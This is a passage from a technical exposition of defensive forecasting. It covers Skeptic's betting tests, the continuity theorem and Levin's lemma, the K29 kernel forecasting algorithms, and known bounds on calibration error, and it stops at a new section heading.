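The left side is the average error over the rounds with forecasts near $p^*$, and the sum $\sum_i I(p_i)$ acts as the number of such rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and capital of at most 20, the bound is 0.7 after 50 of these rounds, which is almost useless, and 0.13 after 1,000. If we let $I$ depend on $x_n$ as well as on $p_n$, the same bet tests whether Forecaster has used the side information.

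### Mixing tests

Skeptic can run all these tests at once by giving each one an account. Suppose that account $j$ starts with a share $w_j$ of the capital, uses the bump $I_j$ and bets the fraction $\varepsilon_j$, which is negative if the account sells. By round $n$ the account has grown by a factor

$$G_j = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1 + \varepsilon_j I_j(p_i)(y_i - p_i)\bigr),$$

and Skeptic's total stake at the price $p$ is

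$$S_n(p) = \sum_j w_j\,\varepsilon_j\,I_j(p)\,G_j.$$

Suppose Skeptic places bumps at 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1 and opens a buying account and a selling account for each, dividing the starting capital equally among the 202 accounts. If one account grows 12,000-fold, the total is at least 59 times the starting capital, even if all the others lose everything. Mixing the accounts therefore weakens the evidence by at most a factor of 202.

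Shafer calls a mixture of this kind quasi-universal. It tests for the failures we care about, such as poor calibration and neglect of side information, but may miss subtler ones. For example, a mixture of calibration tests may not detect a violation of the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes exactly how far the running total of errors should fluctuate.

### The theorem

So far Skeptic has bet after seeing the forecast. Vovk and colleagues instead have Skeptic move first in each round $n$, announcing a continuous function $S_n$ that gives the stake for every possible price. Forecaster then chooses $p_n$, Reality chooses $y_n$, and Skeptic's capital changes by $S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n)$.

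Skeptic can still respond to the price as before, but Forecaster now knows what the response will be. A real opponent might not agree to reveal this, but in defensive forecasting Forecaster picks the test and also plays Skeptic's part, computing the stakes from the record.

The theorem states that Forecaster can always play so that Skeptic's capital never increases, whatever Reality does:

$$\mathcal{K}_0 \ge \mathcal{K}_1 \ge \mathcal{K}_2 \ge \cdots$$

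The proof is a rule for choosing the forecast.

- If $S_n(p) = 0$ for some $p$, Forecaster announces that $p$. Skeptic holds no tickets and gains nothing.
- If $S_n$ is always positive, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic buys at the highest possible price, and the gain $S_n(1)(y_n - 1)$ is zero or negative.
- If $S_n$ is always negative, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic sells at the lowest possible price, and the gain $S_n(0)\,y_n$ is zero or negative.

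These are the only cases, because a continuous function that is positive at one point and negative at another has a zero in between. Forecaster doesn't need to know the stakes for later rounds, and the proof doesn't use the ban on bankruptcy.

Suppose that Skeptic buys $S(p) = 0.6 - p$ tickets at price $p$. Skeptic then buys below 0.6 and sells above it, like someone who believes that the probability is 0.6. Forecaster announces 0.6, so Skeptic makes no bet. If Forecaster had announced 0.5, Skeptic would have bought 0.1 tickets and gained 0.05 if the outcome was 1.

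Suppose instead that $S(p) = 2 - p$. Skeptic buys at least one ticket at every price, so $S$ has no zero, and Forecaster says 1. Skeptic then buys one ticket for 1, breaking even if the event happens and losing 1 if it doesn't. At any lower price, Skeptic would profit if the event happened. At 0.9, for example, Skeptic would buy 1.1 tickets and gain 0.11.

Perdomo and Recht use a slightly different rule, which they call anticorrelation search. It forecasts 1 if $S(1)$ is zero or positive, and otherwise forecasts 0 if $S(0)$ is zero or negative. If neither holds, $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and the rule finds a zero by repeatedly halving the interval. Ten halvings locate the zero to within 0.001. The stake at the resulting forecast may not be exactly zero, but Skeptic can't gain more than $|S_n(p_n)|$ in a round. If Forecaster keeps this amount below $\delta/2^n$ in round $n$,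 Skeptic's capital never exceeds $1 + \delta$.

The rules can give different forecasts. If $S(p) = p - 0.4$, Skeptic buys when the price is above 0.4 and sells when it is below 0.4. The rule in the proof gives 0.4 and anticorrelation search gives 1. Skeptic can't profit from either forecast, or from a forecast of 0. The theorem only requires a forecast that Skeptic can't profit from, and several widely different forecasts may meet that requirement.

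*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* calls the two-outcome case of the theorem mathematically trivial. The theorem turns any continuous test into a forecasting method, but whether the forecasts are useful depends on the test.

### From weak tests to calibration

The bets on the average error are a weak test. The strategy that always buys $\varepsilon\mathcal{K}_{n-1}$ tickets has a positive stake at every price, so Forecaster says 1 in every round. The outcomes then never exceed the forecasts, so Forecaster passes the test.

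With a buying account and a selling account, the stake still doesn't depend on the current price. It is positive if the buying account has more money and negative if the selling account has more. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, Forecaster's strategy becomes to forecast 1 when the sum of the errors so far is positive and 0 when it is negative. When the sum is exactly zero, Forecaster may give any forecast. Choosing 0 in that case gives Ben's rule of repeating the previous day's outcome, which is a perfect defense against a test based only on averages.

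Using bumps to make the stake depend on the price forces the forecasts to be calibrated. If Forecaster defends against the mixture of 202 accounts, Skeptic's total capital never exceeds 1. No account can be negative, so none can hold more than 1, and none can have grown more than 202-fold. We can therefore put $C = 202$ into the bound for each bump. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average error near any of the 101 values is at most 0.153 after 1,000 rounds with forecasts near that value. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 10,000 such rounds, it is at most 0.061. The selling accounts give the same bound in the other direction. These bounds hold for every sequence of outcomes.

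### Defensive play on Dawid's sequence

We can follow a small defensive forecaster by hand against Dawid's Reality, which plays 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

In one example, Skeptic uses two broad test functions, $1 - p$, which gives most weight to low forecasts, and $p$, which gives most weight to high ones. Each function has a buying account and a selling account. The four accounts start with 1/4 each, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The total stake is then linear in $p$, so its values at 0 and 1 determine where it is zero.

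| Round | $S(0)$ | $S(1)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.031 | −0.031 | 0 | 1 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 0.094 | −0.031 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.072 | −0.102 | 0.414 | 1 | 0.969 |
| 5 | 0.110 | −0.070 | 0.612 | 0 | 0.969 |
| 6 | 0.082 | −0.116 | 0.414 | 1 | 0.969 |
| 7 | 0.121 | −0.085 | 0.588 | 0 | 0.969 |
| 8 | 0.092 | −0.127 | 0.419 | 1 | 0.969 |

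The round 1 forecast of 0.5 is arbitrary. In round 2 the stake is negative at every price, so Forecaster says 0 and Skeptic loses 0.031. In every later round Forecaster finds a price at which the stake is zero, so Skeptic's capital stays the same.

If play continues, the forecasts eventually alternate between about 0.467 and 0.533. They don't get closer to 0.5 because accounts that bet half their capital can't profit from small errors. If Skeptic adds accounts with smaller and smaller values of $\varepsilon$, bounded capital forces the averages of $(1-p_n)(y_n - p_n)$ and $p_n(y_n - p_n)$ to zero. The average of $(p_n - 0.5)(y_n - p_n)$ must then go to zero too, because it is a linear combination of the other two. On Dawid's sequence this product is never positive, because the error is positive when the forecast is below 0.5 and negative otherwise. The error is also at least 0.5 in size,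 so the average distance between the forecasts and 0.5 must go to zero.

Vovk and colleagues' stronger conclusion, that $p_n$ itself tends to 0.5, depends on arbitrarily narrow bumps around every point. A bump entirely below 0.5 only covers rounds in which the outcome is 1, so the account that buys there gains every time. In the mixture of 202 accounts with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each forecast of exactly 0.3 multiplies one account by 1.07. That account can't grow more than 202-fold, so Forecaster can announce 0.3 at most 78 times. Accounts that sell limit forecasts above 0.5 in the same way. Only bumps that extend to both sides of 0.5 can contain infinitely many forecasts. In those bumps the positive and negative errors cancel, so the forecasts pass every test in the mixture.

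### Where a jump breaks the proof

The earlier Skeptic buys one ticket when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. This stake is positive at some prices and negative at others but never zero, so none of the three cases in the proof applies. Skeptic can still gain at the endpoints. At a price of 0, Skeptic buys and gains 1 if the event happens, and at a price of 1, Skeptic sells and gains 1 if it doesn't.

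The same failure can be described with sets of forecasts. Let $F_1$ be the set of forecasts at which Skeptic gains nothing if the outcome is 1, and $F_0$ the set at which Skeptic gains nothing if the outcome is 0. Forecaster needs a forecast in both sets. Every forecast is in at least one of them, since no stake can win on both outcomes. If the stake is continuous, both sets are closed, meaning that they contain their own boundary points, and two nonempty closed sets that cover the interval $[0,1]$ must have a point in common. For the stake that jumps, $F_1$ runs from 0.5 to 1 and $F_0$ contains everything from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5, so the sets cover the interval but no forecast is in both.

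If Skeptic did nothing at 0.5, Forecaster could say 0.5 and be safe despite the jump in Skeptic's strategy, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Shafer defends continuity as a condition on tests by appealing to L. E. J. Brouwer's principle that discontinuous functions are not really computable. A program can't decide whether a price is below 0.5 if it sees only finitely many digits of the price. The betting strategies that Shafer and Vovk constructed in 2001 for the classical laws of probability are all continuous or can easily be made continuous, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability leads to a continuous strategy.

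### More than two outcomes

Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Forecaster announces a probability for each, and we can think of these as the prices of three tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1. The prices have to add up to 1. If they added up to 0.9, Skeptic could buy one of each ticket and be sure of gaining 0.1.

Let $P$ be the list of prices, $S(P)$ the list of Skeptic's stakes at those prices, and $y$ the list with a 1 for the actual outcome and 0 for the others. Skeptic's gain is $S(P)\cdot(y - P)$, the sum of each stake times its price change. Forecaster needs a $P$ for which this gain is zero or negative for every outcome.

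*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* looks for a list of probabilities $P$, used as prices, at which Skeptic cannot gain. It adds Skeptic's stakes $S(P)$ to $P$, which raises the price of what Skeptic is buying and lowers the price of what Skeptic is selling. The result may not be a list of probabilities, so the paper replaces it with the nearest list that is. If $S$ is continuous, this operation is a continuous map from the set of probability lists to itself, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some $P$ maps to itself. At that $P$, either Skeptic makes no trade or $S(P)$ points directly out of the set of probability lists, and in both cases no outcome can give Skeptic a gain.

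With two outcomes, this map adds $S(p)$ to $p$ and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The fixed points are the zeros of $S$, the forecast 1 if $S(1) \ge 0$, and the forecast 0 if $S(0) \le 0$. The forecasts chosen in the different cases of the binary proof are therefore all fixed points of the same map.

Suppose the three outcomes are sun, cloud and rain, and Skeptic buys one ticket on sun and one on cloud whatever the prices. Forecaster can set the probability of rain to 0 and divide the rest between sun and cloud in any way. Skeptic then pays 1 for the two tickets, gets 1 back if it is sunny or cloudy, and loses 1 if it rains.

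Foster and Hart prove the same inequality from Brouwer's theorem and trace it to Hartman and Stampacchia's 1966 work on variational inequalities. The argument shows that suitable prices exist but doesn't give an efficient way to find them, and *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* leaves finding an efficient method as an open problem. Repeated halving is enough to find the prices only when there are two outcomes.

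Akimichi Takemura obtained a more general version in 2004. Vovk states it in *Predictions as statements and decisions* for outcomes in any compact metric space, such as a finite set or the temperatures between two limits, inclusive. Skeptic announces a function $F(y, P)$, which is Skeptic's gain if Forecaster then announces the distribution $P$ and the outcome is $y$. The average of $F(y, P)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$ must be at most zero, so Skeptic can make only bets that Forecaster's own prices allow. $F$ must also be lower semicontinuous, a weaker condition than continuity. By Takemura's lemma, some forecast $P^*$ then satisfies $F(y, P^*) \le 0$ for every outcome $y$.

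For the proof, let $\phi(Q, P)$ be Skeptic's average gain when Forecaster announces $P$ and the outcome is really drawn from $Q$. By assumption $\phi(P, P) \le 0$ for every $P$. A minimax theorem of Ky Fan then provides a $P^*$ such that

$$\phi(Q, P^*) \le \sup_P \phi(P, P) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

$Q$ can be a distribution that puts all its probability on a single outcome $y$, in which case the inequality becomes $F(y, P^*) \le 0$.

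### Levin's lemma

Leonid Levin had stated a closely related result in 1976, in the theory of algorithmic randomness, which asks when a single sequence looks as if a given distribution had produced it. A randomness test in Levin's sense is a function $t(\omega, P)$ that measures how strongly the outcome $\omega$ counts against $P$. It has to be lower semicontinuous, and its average over outcomes drawn from $P$ can be at most 1. Here $\omega$ can be an entire infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Levin's lemma states that for any such test on a compact space, there is a distribution $P$ with

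$$t(\omega, P) \le 1 \quad \text{for every outcome } \omega.$$

We can think of $t$ as the final capital of a Skeptic who starts with 1 and bets once on the whole sequence. The gain is then $t - 1$, whose average under $P$ is at most zero, and Levin's lemma becomes Takemura's with $F = t - 1$. Levin's proof extends the argument about $F_0$ and $F_1$ to any number of outcomes. It uses one closed set of forecasts for each outcome, and a theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz shows that these sets all have a point in common.

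Levin applied the lemma to a universal test, which is at least as sensitive as any other test in its class, up to a constant factor. This yields a neutral measure, a distribution against which no outcome counts as evidence. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (Canel, 2026) describes an arms race between tests and distributions. A stronger test requires a distribution to spread its probability more carefully, but a more complicated distribution gives the test more information to use against it. Levin's fixed point is a distribution that withstands the universal test even when the test uses this information.

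Compactness is essential. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) shows that the natural numbers, which are not compact, have no neutral measure. Under any distribution, the probability of a number approaches zero as the numbers grow, so a test can take ever higher values on larger numbers and still average at most 1.

A forecaster also could not use a neutral measure. Gács notes in *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space* that Levin's paper contained no proofs. He shows that under Gács's own definition of a test, no program can approximate a neutral measure, even from one side. Levin put extra conditions on his tests, but Vovk considers this only a partial remedy. A distribution over entire sequences would also have to assign probabilities to the side information $x_n$, which Forecaster has no reason to predict.

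The forecasting game avoids both problems because Forecaster only has to defend against one chosen strategy, rather than all possible tests, and only has to find a forecast for one round at a time. If the strategy is computable, Forecaster can compute the forecasts.

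## Forecasting algorithms and their calibration errors

Defending against a mixture of accounts gives calibrated forecasts, but Forecaster has to choose the bumps and betting fractions and keep track of the capital in every account. Vovk and colleagues found in trials that the betting fraction $\varepsilon$ hardly affected the forecasts as long as it was not too large, so they let it shrink towards zero. In this limit, the forecast depends only on a weighted sum of past errors, and Forecaster no longer has to track the accounts.

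### The K29 algorithm

Suppose that each bump $I_j$ has a buying account and a selling account, and that all accounts start with the same capital. Apart from a constant factor, the total stake at price $p$ in round $n$ is

$$S_n(p) = \sum_j \varepsilon I_j(p)\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1 + \varepsilon I_j(p_i)(y_i - p_i)\bigr) - \prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(1 - \varepsilon I_j(p_i)(y_i - p_i)\bigr)\right].$$

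If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the two products are close to $1 \pm \varepsilon\sum_i I_j(p_i)(y_i - p_i)$, because all further terms contain $\varepsilon^2$ or a higher power. The 1s cancel, which leaves

$$S_n(p) \approx 2\varepsilon^2 \sum_j A_j\,I_j(p),$$

where $A_j$ is the sum of the past errors, each weighted by the height of bump $j$ at that round's forecast.

The factor $2\varepsilon^2$ affects the size of the stake but not its sign or its zeros, so Forecaster can leave it out. Writing out $A_j$ and adding up over the bumps first gives

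$$S_n(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} K(p, p_i)(y_i - p_i), \qquad K(p,p_i) = \sum_j I_j(p)I_j(p_i).$$

The function $K$ is a kernel, a measure of how similar two forecasts are. It is large if the same bumps cover both forecasts and close to zero if no bump covers both. For densely spaced bell-shaped bumps of width $\sigma$, it is approximately proportional to $\exp(-(p-p_i)^2/4\sigma^2)$.

If $S_n(p)$ is positive, past forecasts near $p$ have been too low. If it is negative, they have been too high. Forecaster announces a $p$ at which the weighted errors sum to zero. If there is no such $p$, Forecaster announces 1 or 0 by the rule in the theorem's proof. Vovk and colleagues named this algorithm K29, after a proof that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1929.

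We can work through three rounds with $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes the kernel $\exp(-(p-p_i)^2/0.04)$.

1. There are no past errors, so any forecast will do. Forecaster says 0.5 and the outcome is 1. The error is 0.5.
2. Now $S_2(p) = 0.5\exp(-(p-0.5)^2/0.04)$, which is positive everywhere. Forecaster says 1 and the outcome is 0. The error is −1.
3. Now $S_3(p) = 0.5\exp(-(p-0.5)^2/0.04) - \exp(-(p-1)^2/0.04)$. Setting this to zero and taking logarithms gives $p = 0.75 - 0.04\ln 2$, or about 0.722.

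If the two errors had been equal in size, the third forecast would have been 0.75, halfway between the first two. The error at 1 was larger, so the third forecast is slightly below 0.75.

Vovk and colleagues' program finds the zero of $S_n$ by repeated halving. In round 3 it tries 0.5, where $S_3$ is positive, and discards everything below. It then tries 0.75, where $S_3$ is negative, and discards everything above. After ten steps it announces the midpoint of the remaining interval. It doesn't have to check the endpoints separately, because if $S_n$ is positive everywhere, the search always keeps the upper half and ends at 0.9995.

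### A comparison with Laplace's rule

Vovk and colleagues ran K29 with $\sigma = 0.01$ alongside Laplace's rule on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable. The researchers then extended the sequence with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones.

Laplace's rule gives every past round the same weight, so it reacts slowly. With about 500 ones in the first 1,000 rounds, its forecast is about 0.25 at round 2,000 and only gets back to about 0.5 by round 3,000. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. Its forecasts rose towards 1 once the ones began, but stayed around 0.5 for a while on the way.

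K29 has no separate mechanism for detecting a change. After a run of zeros, the errors near the old forecast have a negative sum, and Forecaster then has to look for a zero of $S_n$ elsewhere. The experiment consists of plots for one artificial sequence, with no accuracy score, so it shows how the algorithm behaves but not how well it would predict in practice.

### Why the error grows like a square root

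The guarantee for K29 follows from expanding a square. Let $\Phi(p)$ be the list of bump values $(I_1(p), I_2(p), \dots)$, known as the features of $p$. The kernel is then the inner product $K(p,p') = \Phi(p)\cdot\Phi(p')$. Now add up the errors, each multiplied by the features of its forecast:

$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,\Phi(p_i).$$

Entry $j$ of $V_n$ is the sum of the errors weighted by bump $j$. If the forecasts are calibrated, all the entries are small compared with $n$. Also, $S_n(p) = \Phi(p)\cdot V_{n-1}$, so the squared length of $V$ changes in round $n$ as follows:

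$$\|V_n\|^2 = \|V_{n-1}\|^2 + 2S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n) + (y_n - p_n)^2K(p_n,p_n).$$

The cross term $2S_n(p_n)(y_n - p_n)$ is twice Skeptic's gain in that round, and K29 picks $p_n$ so that this gain is zero or negative whatever the outcome. The squared length therefore grows by at most $(y_n-p_n)^2K(p_n,p_n)$. If $K(p,p)$ is never more than $c^2$, then after $T$ rounds

$$\|V_T\| \le c\sqrt{T}.$$

In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, $K(p,p)$ is 1 and the squared length after two rounds is 1.248. The third forecast makes the cross term zero, so the squared length grows by 0.077 if the outcome is 1 and by 0.522 if it is 0.

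Perdomo and Recht trace the argument to Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. That proof assumes the errors are random with mean zero given the past, so the cross terms vanish on average. K29 doesn't need this assumption, because Forecaster chooses each $p_n$ so that the cross term is never positive.

The bound covers every test function that is a weighted combination of the features, $f(p) = v\cdot\Phi(p)$. For such a function, the sum of $f(p_n)(y_n - p_n)$ equals $v\cdot V_T$, which is at most $\|v\|c\sqrt{T}$ in absolute value. The smallest possible $\|v\|$ for a given $f$ is its norm, $\|f\|$, so the bound becomes $\|f\|c\sqrt{T}$. Forecaster does not need to know which $f$ someone will use.

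Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, halves this bound with a version called K29*. Because $y$ is either 0 or 1,

$$(y-p)^2 = p(1-p) + (1-2p)(y-p).$$

The term $(1-2p)(y-p)$ has the form of a bet, so Forecaster can defend against it together with the others by looking for a zero of

$$S_n^*(p) = S_n(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}K(p,p)(1-2p).$$

The squared length then grows by at most $p_n(1-p_n)K(p_n,p_n)$ per round. This is at most $c^2/4$, so $\|V_T\| \le \frac{c}{2}\sqrt{T}$. The added term also moves the forecasts towards 0.5. In the example, K29* forecasts 0.5 in the first round, where K29 allows any forecast. After the first success, K29* forecasts about 0.694, while K29 forecasts 1.

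Vovk also proves that this bound is tight. For any forecast $p_n$, at least one of the two outcomes makes $S_n^*(p_n)(y_n-p_n)$ zero or positive. If Reality always plays that outcome, $\|V_T\|^2$ is at least the sum of $p_n(1-p_n)K(p_n,p_n)$, which is also the upper bound that K29* guarantees.

### Side information and resolution

To use side information, Forecaster replaces $K(p,p_i)$ with a kernel that also compares $x_n$ with $x_i$, for example by multiplying a kernel for forecasts by a kernel for side information. A past error then has a large weight only if both the forecast and the circumstances were similar. The same proof gives Vovk's bound for K29*:

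$$\left|\sum_{n=1}^{T} f(p_n,x_n)(y_n-p_n)\right| \le \frac{c}{2}\,\|f\|\sqrt{T}.$$

For K29 the bound is twice as large. Test functions that depend only on $p$ check calibration. Vovk uses the word "resolution" for checks with functions that depend only on $x$, and calls the joint check "calibration-cum-resolution". The joint check corresponds to Shafer's notion of resolution, and it is stricter than the two separate checks put together. In this invented record of 400 days, each cell gives the number of rainy days:

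| | Humid morning | Dry morning | All mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.4 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Forecast 0.6 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Both forecasts | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

It rained on 40 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 60 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.6, so the forecasts are calibrated. They also pass a check on humidity alone, because the average forecast was 0.5 on both humid and dry mornings, and it rained on half of the humid mornings and half of the dry ones. But on humid mornings with a forecast of 0.4, it rained half the time. A test function concentrated on those mornings detects the error.

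Vovk shows that, with a suitable kernel, the average of $f(p_n,x_n)(y_n-p_n)$ tends to zero for every continuous $f$, provided that the side information comes from a compact space, such as lists of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1. The bell-shaped Gaussian kernel used above, extended to side information, is suitable for any width $\sigma$, which Vovk finds somewhat counterintuitive. Combinations of wide bells can approximate any continuous function, including narrow bumps, but if a combination has a large norm, the bound on its average is weak until $T$ is very large.

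### The constant for smooth calibration

The smooth calibration error is the largest value of $\left|\sum_n f(p_n)(y_n-p_n)\right|$ over all test functions $f$ that stay between −1 and 1 and change by no more than the forecast changes. To bound it, we need a kernel that gives every such $f$ a small norm. Vovk uses the Fermi–Sobolev norm,

$$\|f\|^2 = \bar f^{\,2} + \int_0^1 f'(t)^2\,dt,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of $f$ over the interval $[0,1]$. The norm is small for functions that are neither large on average nor steep, and its kernel is

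$$K(p,p') = \tfrac12\min(p,p')^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,1-p')^2 + \tfrac56.$$

The average of $f$ is at most 1 in absolute value, and so is its slope, so $\|f\| \le \sqrt2$. The largest value of $K(p,p)$ is $\frac12 + \frac56 = \frac43$, at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. K29 therefore has a smooth calibration error of at most

$$\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac43}\cdot\sqrt{T} = \sqrt{\tfrac{8T}{3}} \approx 1.63\sqrt{T}.$$

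Perdomo and Recht give the bound as $\sqrt{2T}$, about $1.41\sqrt{T}$, which omits the factor from the kernel but has the same rate. K29* halves K29's bound from about $1.63\sqrt{T}$ to about $0.82\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 rounds, the bounds are 163 for K29 and 82 for K29*, or 0.016 and 0.008 per round.

Narrower tests have larger norms. For example, suppose a test function equals 1 between 0.31 and 0.39 and falls linearly to 0 at 0.29 and 0.41. Vovk's formula for such functions gives K29* a bound of about $5.8\sqrt{T}$, or roughly 5,800 in a million rounds. If a tenth of the forecasts get full weight, their average error is at most 0.058. If only 5,000 do, the bound on their average error is useless because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error. In general, the number of forecasts near a value has to be well above $\sqrt{T}$ for the theorem to give a useful bound on their average error.

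In one respect, these guarantees are better than those of the true probabilities. With the constant feature $\Phi = 1$, K29* keeps the sum of all errors within $\frac12\sqrt{T}$ at every $T$. But if Reality tosses a fair coin and Forecaster always gives the true probability, 0.5, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the sum of the errors will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. Vovk has little doubt that the true probabilities would still be more useful, so he concludes that they must be better in some other respect, but he doesn't know which. He calls this the puzzle of the iterated logarithm.

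### Running time

If each forecast has $d$ features, Forecaster can store $V_{n-1}$ and compute $S_n(p)$ in about $d$ operations. Perdomo and Recht conclude that each forecast takes time proportional to $d$, up to a logarithmic factor from the halvings.

The Gaussian and Fermi–Sobolev kernels correspond to infinitely many features, so Forecaster works with the kernel directly and evaluates it once for each past round at each halving. Ignoring logarithmic factors, round $n$ takes time proportional to $n$, and $T$ rounds take time proportional to $T^2$. In round 1,000, ten halvings need 9,990 kernel evaluations.

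An approximate zero of $S_n$ is enough. If $|S_n(p_n)|$ is at most $\delta$, the cross term adds at most $2\delta$ to the squared length of $V$ in that round, so the square-root rate still holds.

### Rounding at random

Smooth calibration doesn't protect people who act on whether a forecast crosses a sharp cutoff. Forecaster can protect them by randomly rounding each forecast to a point on the grid $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, as long as Reality must choose the outcome before seeing the rounded forecast.

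K29 first computes a forecast $p_n$. Forecaster then announces one of the two neighbouring grid values, with probabilities that make the average announcement equal to $p_n$. With $m = 20$ and $p_n = 0.89$, the announcement is 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. (Perdomo and Recht's statement of the procedure has these probabilities the wrong way round, but their proof uses them in this order.)

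The probability of announcing a particular grid value $g$ is a tent function of the unrounded forecast $p_n$, equal to 1 at $g$ and falling to 0 at the neighbouring grid values. Checking calibration on the rounds where the announced forecast is exactly $g$ is therefore equivalent, on average, to a smooth check that weights each round by this function of $p_n$.

Perdomo and Recht use this fact to bound the error at each grid value separately. To get a good bound on the total over all grid values, we can use the $m+1$ tent functions as the features in K29. At any $p$ at most two of them are positive, and they add up to 1, so $K(p,p)$ is at most 1 and $\|V_T\|$ is at most $\sqrt{T}$. The expected total calibration error then has three parts:

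- The entries of $V_T$ are the weighted errors before rounding. There are $m+1$ of them, so their absolute values add up to at most $\sqrt{m+1}$ times the length of $V_T$, which is at most $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$.
- The number of times Forecaster announces a grid value differs by luck from its expected number. This adds at most $\sqrt{(m+1)T/2}$ in expectation.
- Rounding moves a forecast by at most $1/(2m)$ on average, and so adds at most $T/(2m)$.

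A finer grid makes the third part smaller and the first two larger. They are of the same order when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, and the total is then of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds and $m = 100$, the three parts add up to about 22,200, or 0.022 per round.

*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same tradeoff between $\sqrt{mT}$ and $T/m$ in an older method based on David Blackwell's approachability theorem, which concerns games with several payoffs at once. Hart's minimax proof also leads to the $T^{2/3}$ rate, since an error of $1/N$ per round after $T = N^3$ rounds adds up to $N^2 = T^{2/3}$.

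### The best known rates

The best possible rate depends on how we measure the error. The table gives the best known bounds on the total error over $T$ rounds, ignoring constant factors.

| Error measure | A forecaster can guarantee | Reality can force |
|---|---|---|
| Total calibration error, with a separate group for each forecast value | $T^{0.662942288}$ | $T^{0.54389}$ |
| Smooth calibration error | $T^{0.5}$ | $T^{0.5}$ |

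The total calibration error is $T$ times the $E_T$ defined earlier. The bounds here apply to the expected error of randomised forecasters, because a deterministic forecaster can't keep the error below a fixed fraction of $T$. For two decades the best known upper bound was Foster and Vohra's $T^{2/3}$, and the best known lower bound was $\sqrt{T}$, which Reality can force by tossing a fair coin.

Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to $T^{0.528}$ in 2021 by studying a simpler game, played on a row of empty cells. In each round, one player points at an empty cell. The other player may erase minus signs to the left of it and plus signs to the right, and then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs to remain at the end, and the second wants few.

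Each cell stands for a forecast value, and its sign shows the direction of the error accumulated at that value. A plus at 0.7 means that outcomes have averaged more than 0.7 when the forecast was 0.7. If the chance of a 1 in the next round is 0.6, announcing 0.7 again produces a negative error on average, which reduces the accumulated error. The forecaster can therefore erase pluses to the right of the current probability and minuses to its left.

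In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) let the first player reuse emptied cells. They showed that if the second player can keep the number of remaining signs below about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ on $n$ cells in $n$ rounds, then some forecaster has a calibration error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$. They then found a strategy for the second player that achieves this. It splits the row into halves and treats each half in the same way. When a move in the right half erases many minuses in the left half, the strategy places more minuses from then on, and so leaves fewer pluses. They also used a related argument to raise the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$, which holds even if Reality fixes all the outcomes in advance.

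Dagan and colleagues did not compute a value for $\varepsilon$. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, simplified the strategy and obtained the exponent 0.662942288, the first explicit one below 2/3. The improvement is small in practice. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on calibration error after a million rounds falls from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,830.

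The proofs of both these upper bounds use the minimax theorem, so neither provides an efficient algorithm. Zhang gives an algorithm whose calibration error bound improves on $T^{2/3}$, again by an unspecified amount in the exponent. The algorithm's running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$, or more than $10^{21}$ steps for a million rounds.

The rate for smooth calibration is settled. Ji and Gu credit the $\sqrt{T}$ upper bound to a 2024 paper by Qiao and Zheng, but Vovk's bound for the Fermi–Sobolev kernel already implies it. The lower bound was harder to find because fair coin tosses don't force a large enough error. After a run of 1s, a forecaster can predict slightly more than 0.5 until the errors cancel, and Qiao and Zheng showed that this keeps the smooth calibration error down to a power of $\log T$. The lower bound they proved was only $T^{1/3}$.

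Ji and Gu's Reality penalizes Forecaster for compensating for past errors. It keeps track of the sum of the errors so far and raises the probability of a 1 above 0.5 when the sum is positive. To bring the sum down, Forecaster has to forecast above this raised probability. The forecasts are then too high when they are above 0.5 and, by the same reasoning, too low when they are below it, which the smooth test function $\frac12 - p$ detects. If Forecaster doesn't compensate and the sum reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$ in either direction, Reality repeats the same outcome until the end so the sum can't shrink again. Either way, the expected error is at least $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$, or about $0.058\sqrt{T}$.

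Ji and Gu obtain the same rate for a Reality who simulates Forecaster's average predictions and uses them to fix all the outcomes before the game. The upper bound for K29 holds even if Reality sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. So seeing the forecasts increases the smooth calibration error Reality can force by at most a constant factor. For calibration in the exact sense, it raises the error Reality can force from at most $T^{0.662942288}$ to a fixed fraction of $T$.

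## What forecasts built from past errors are good for

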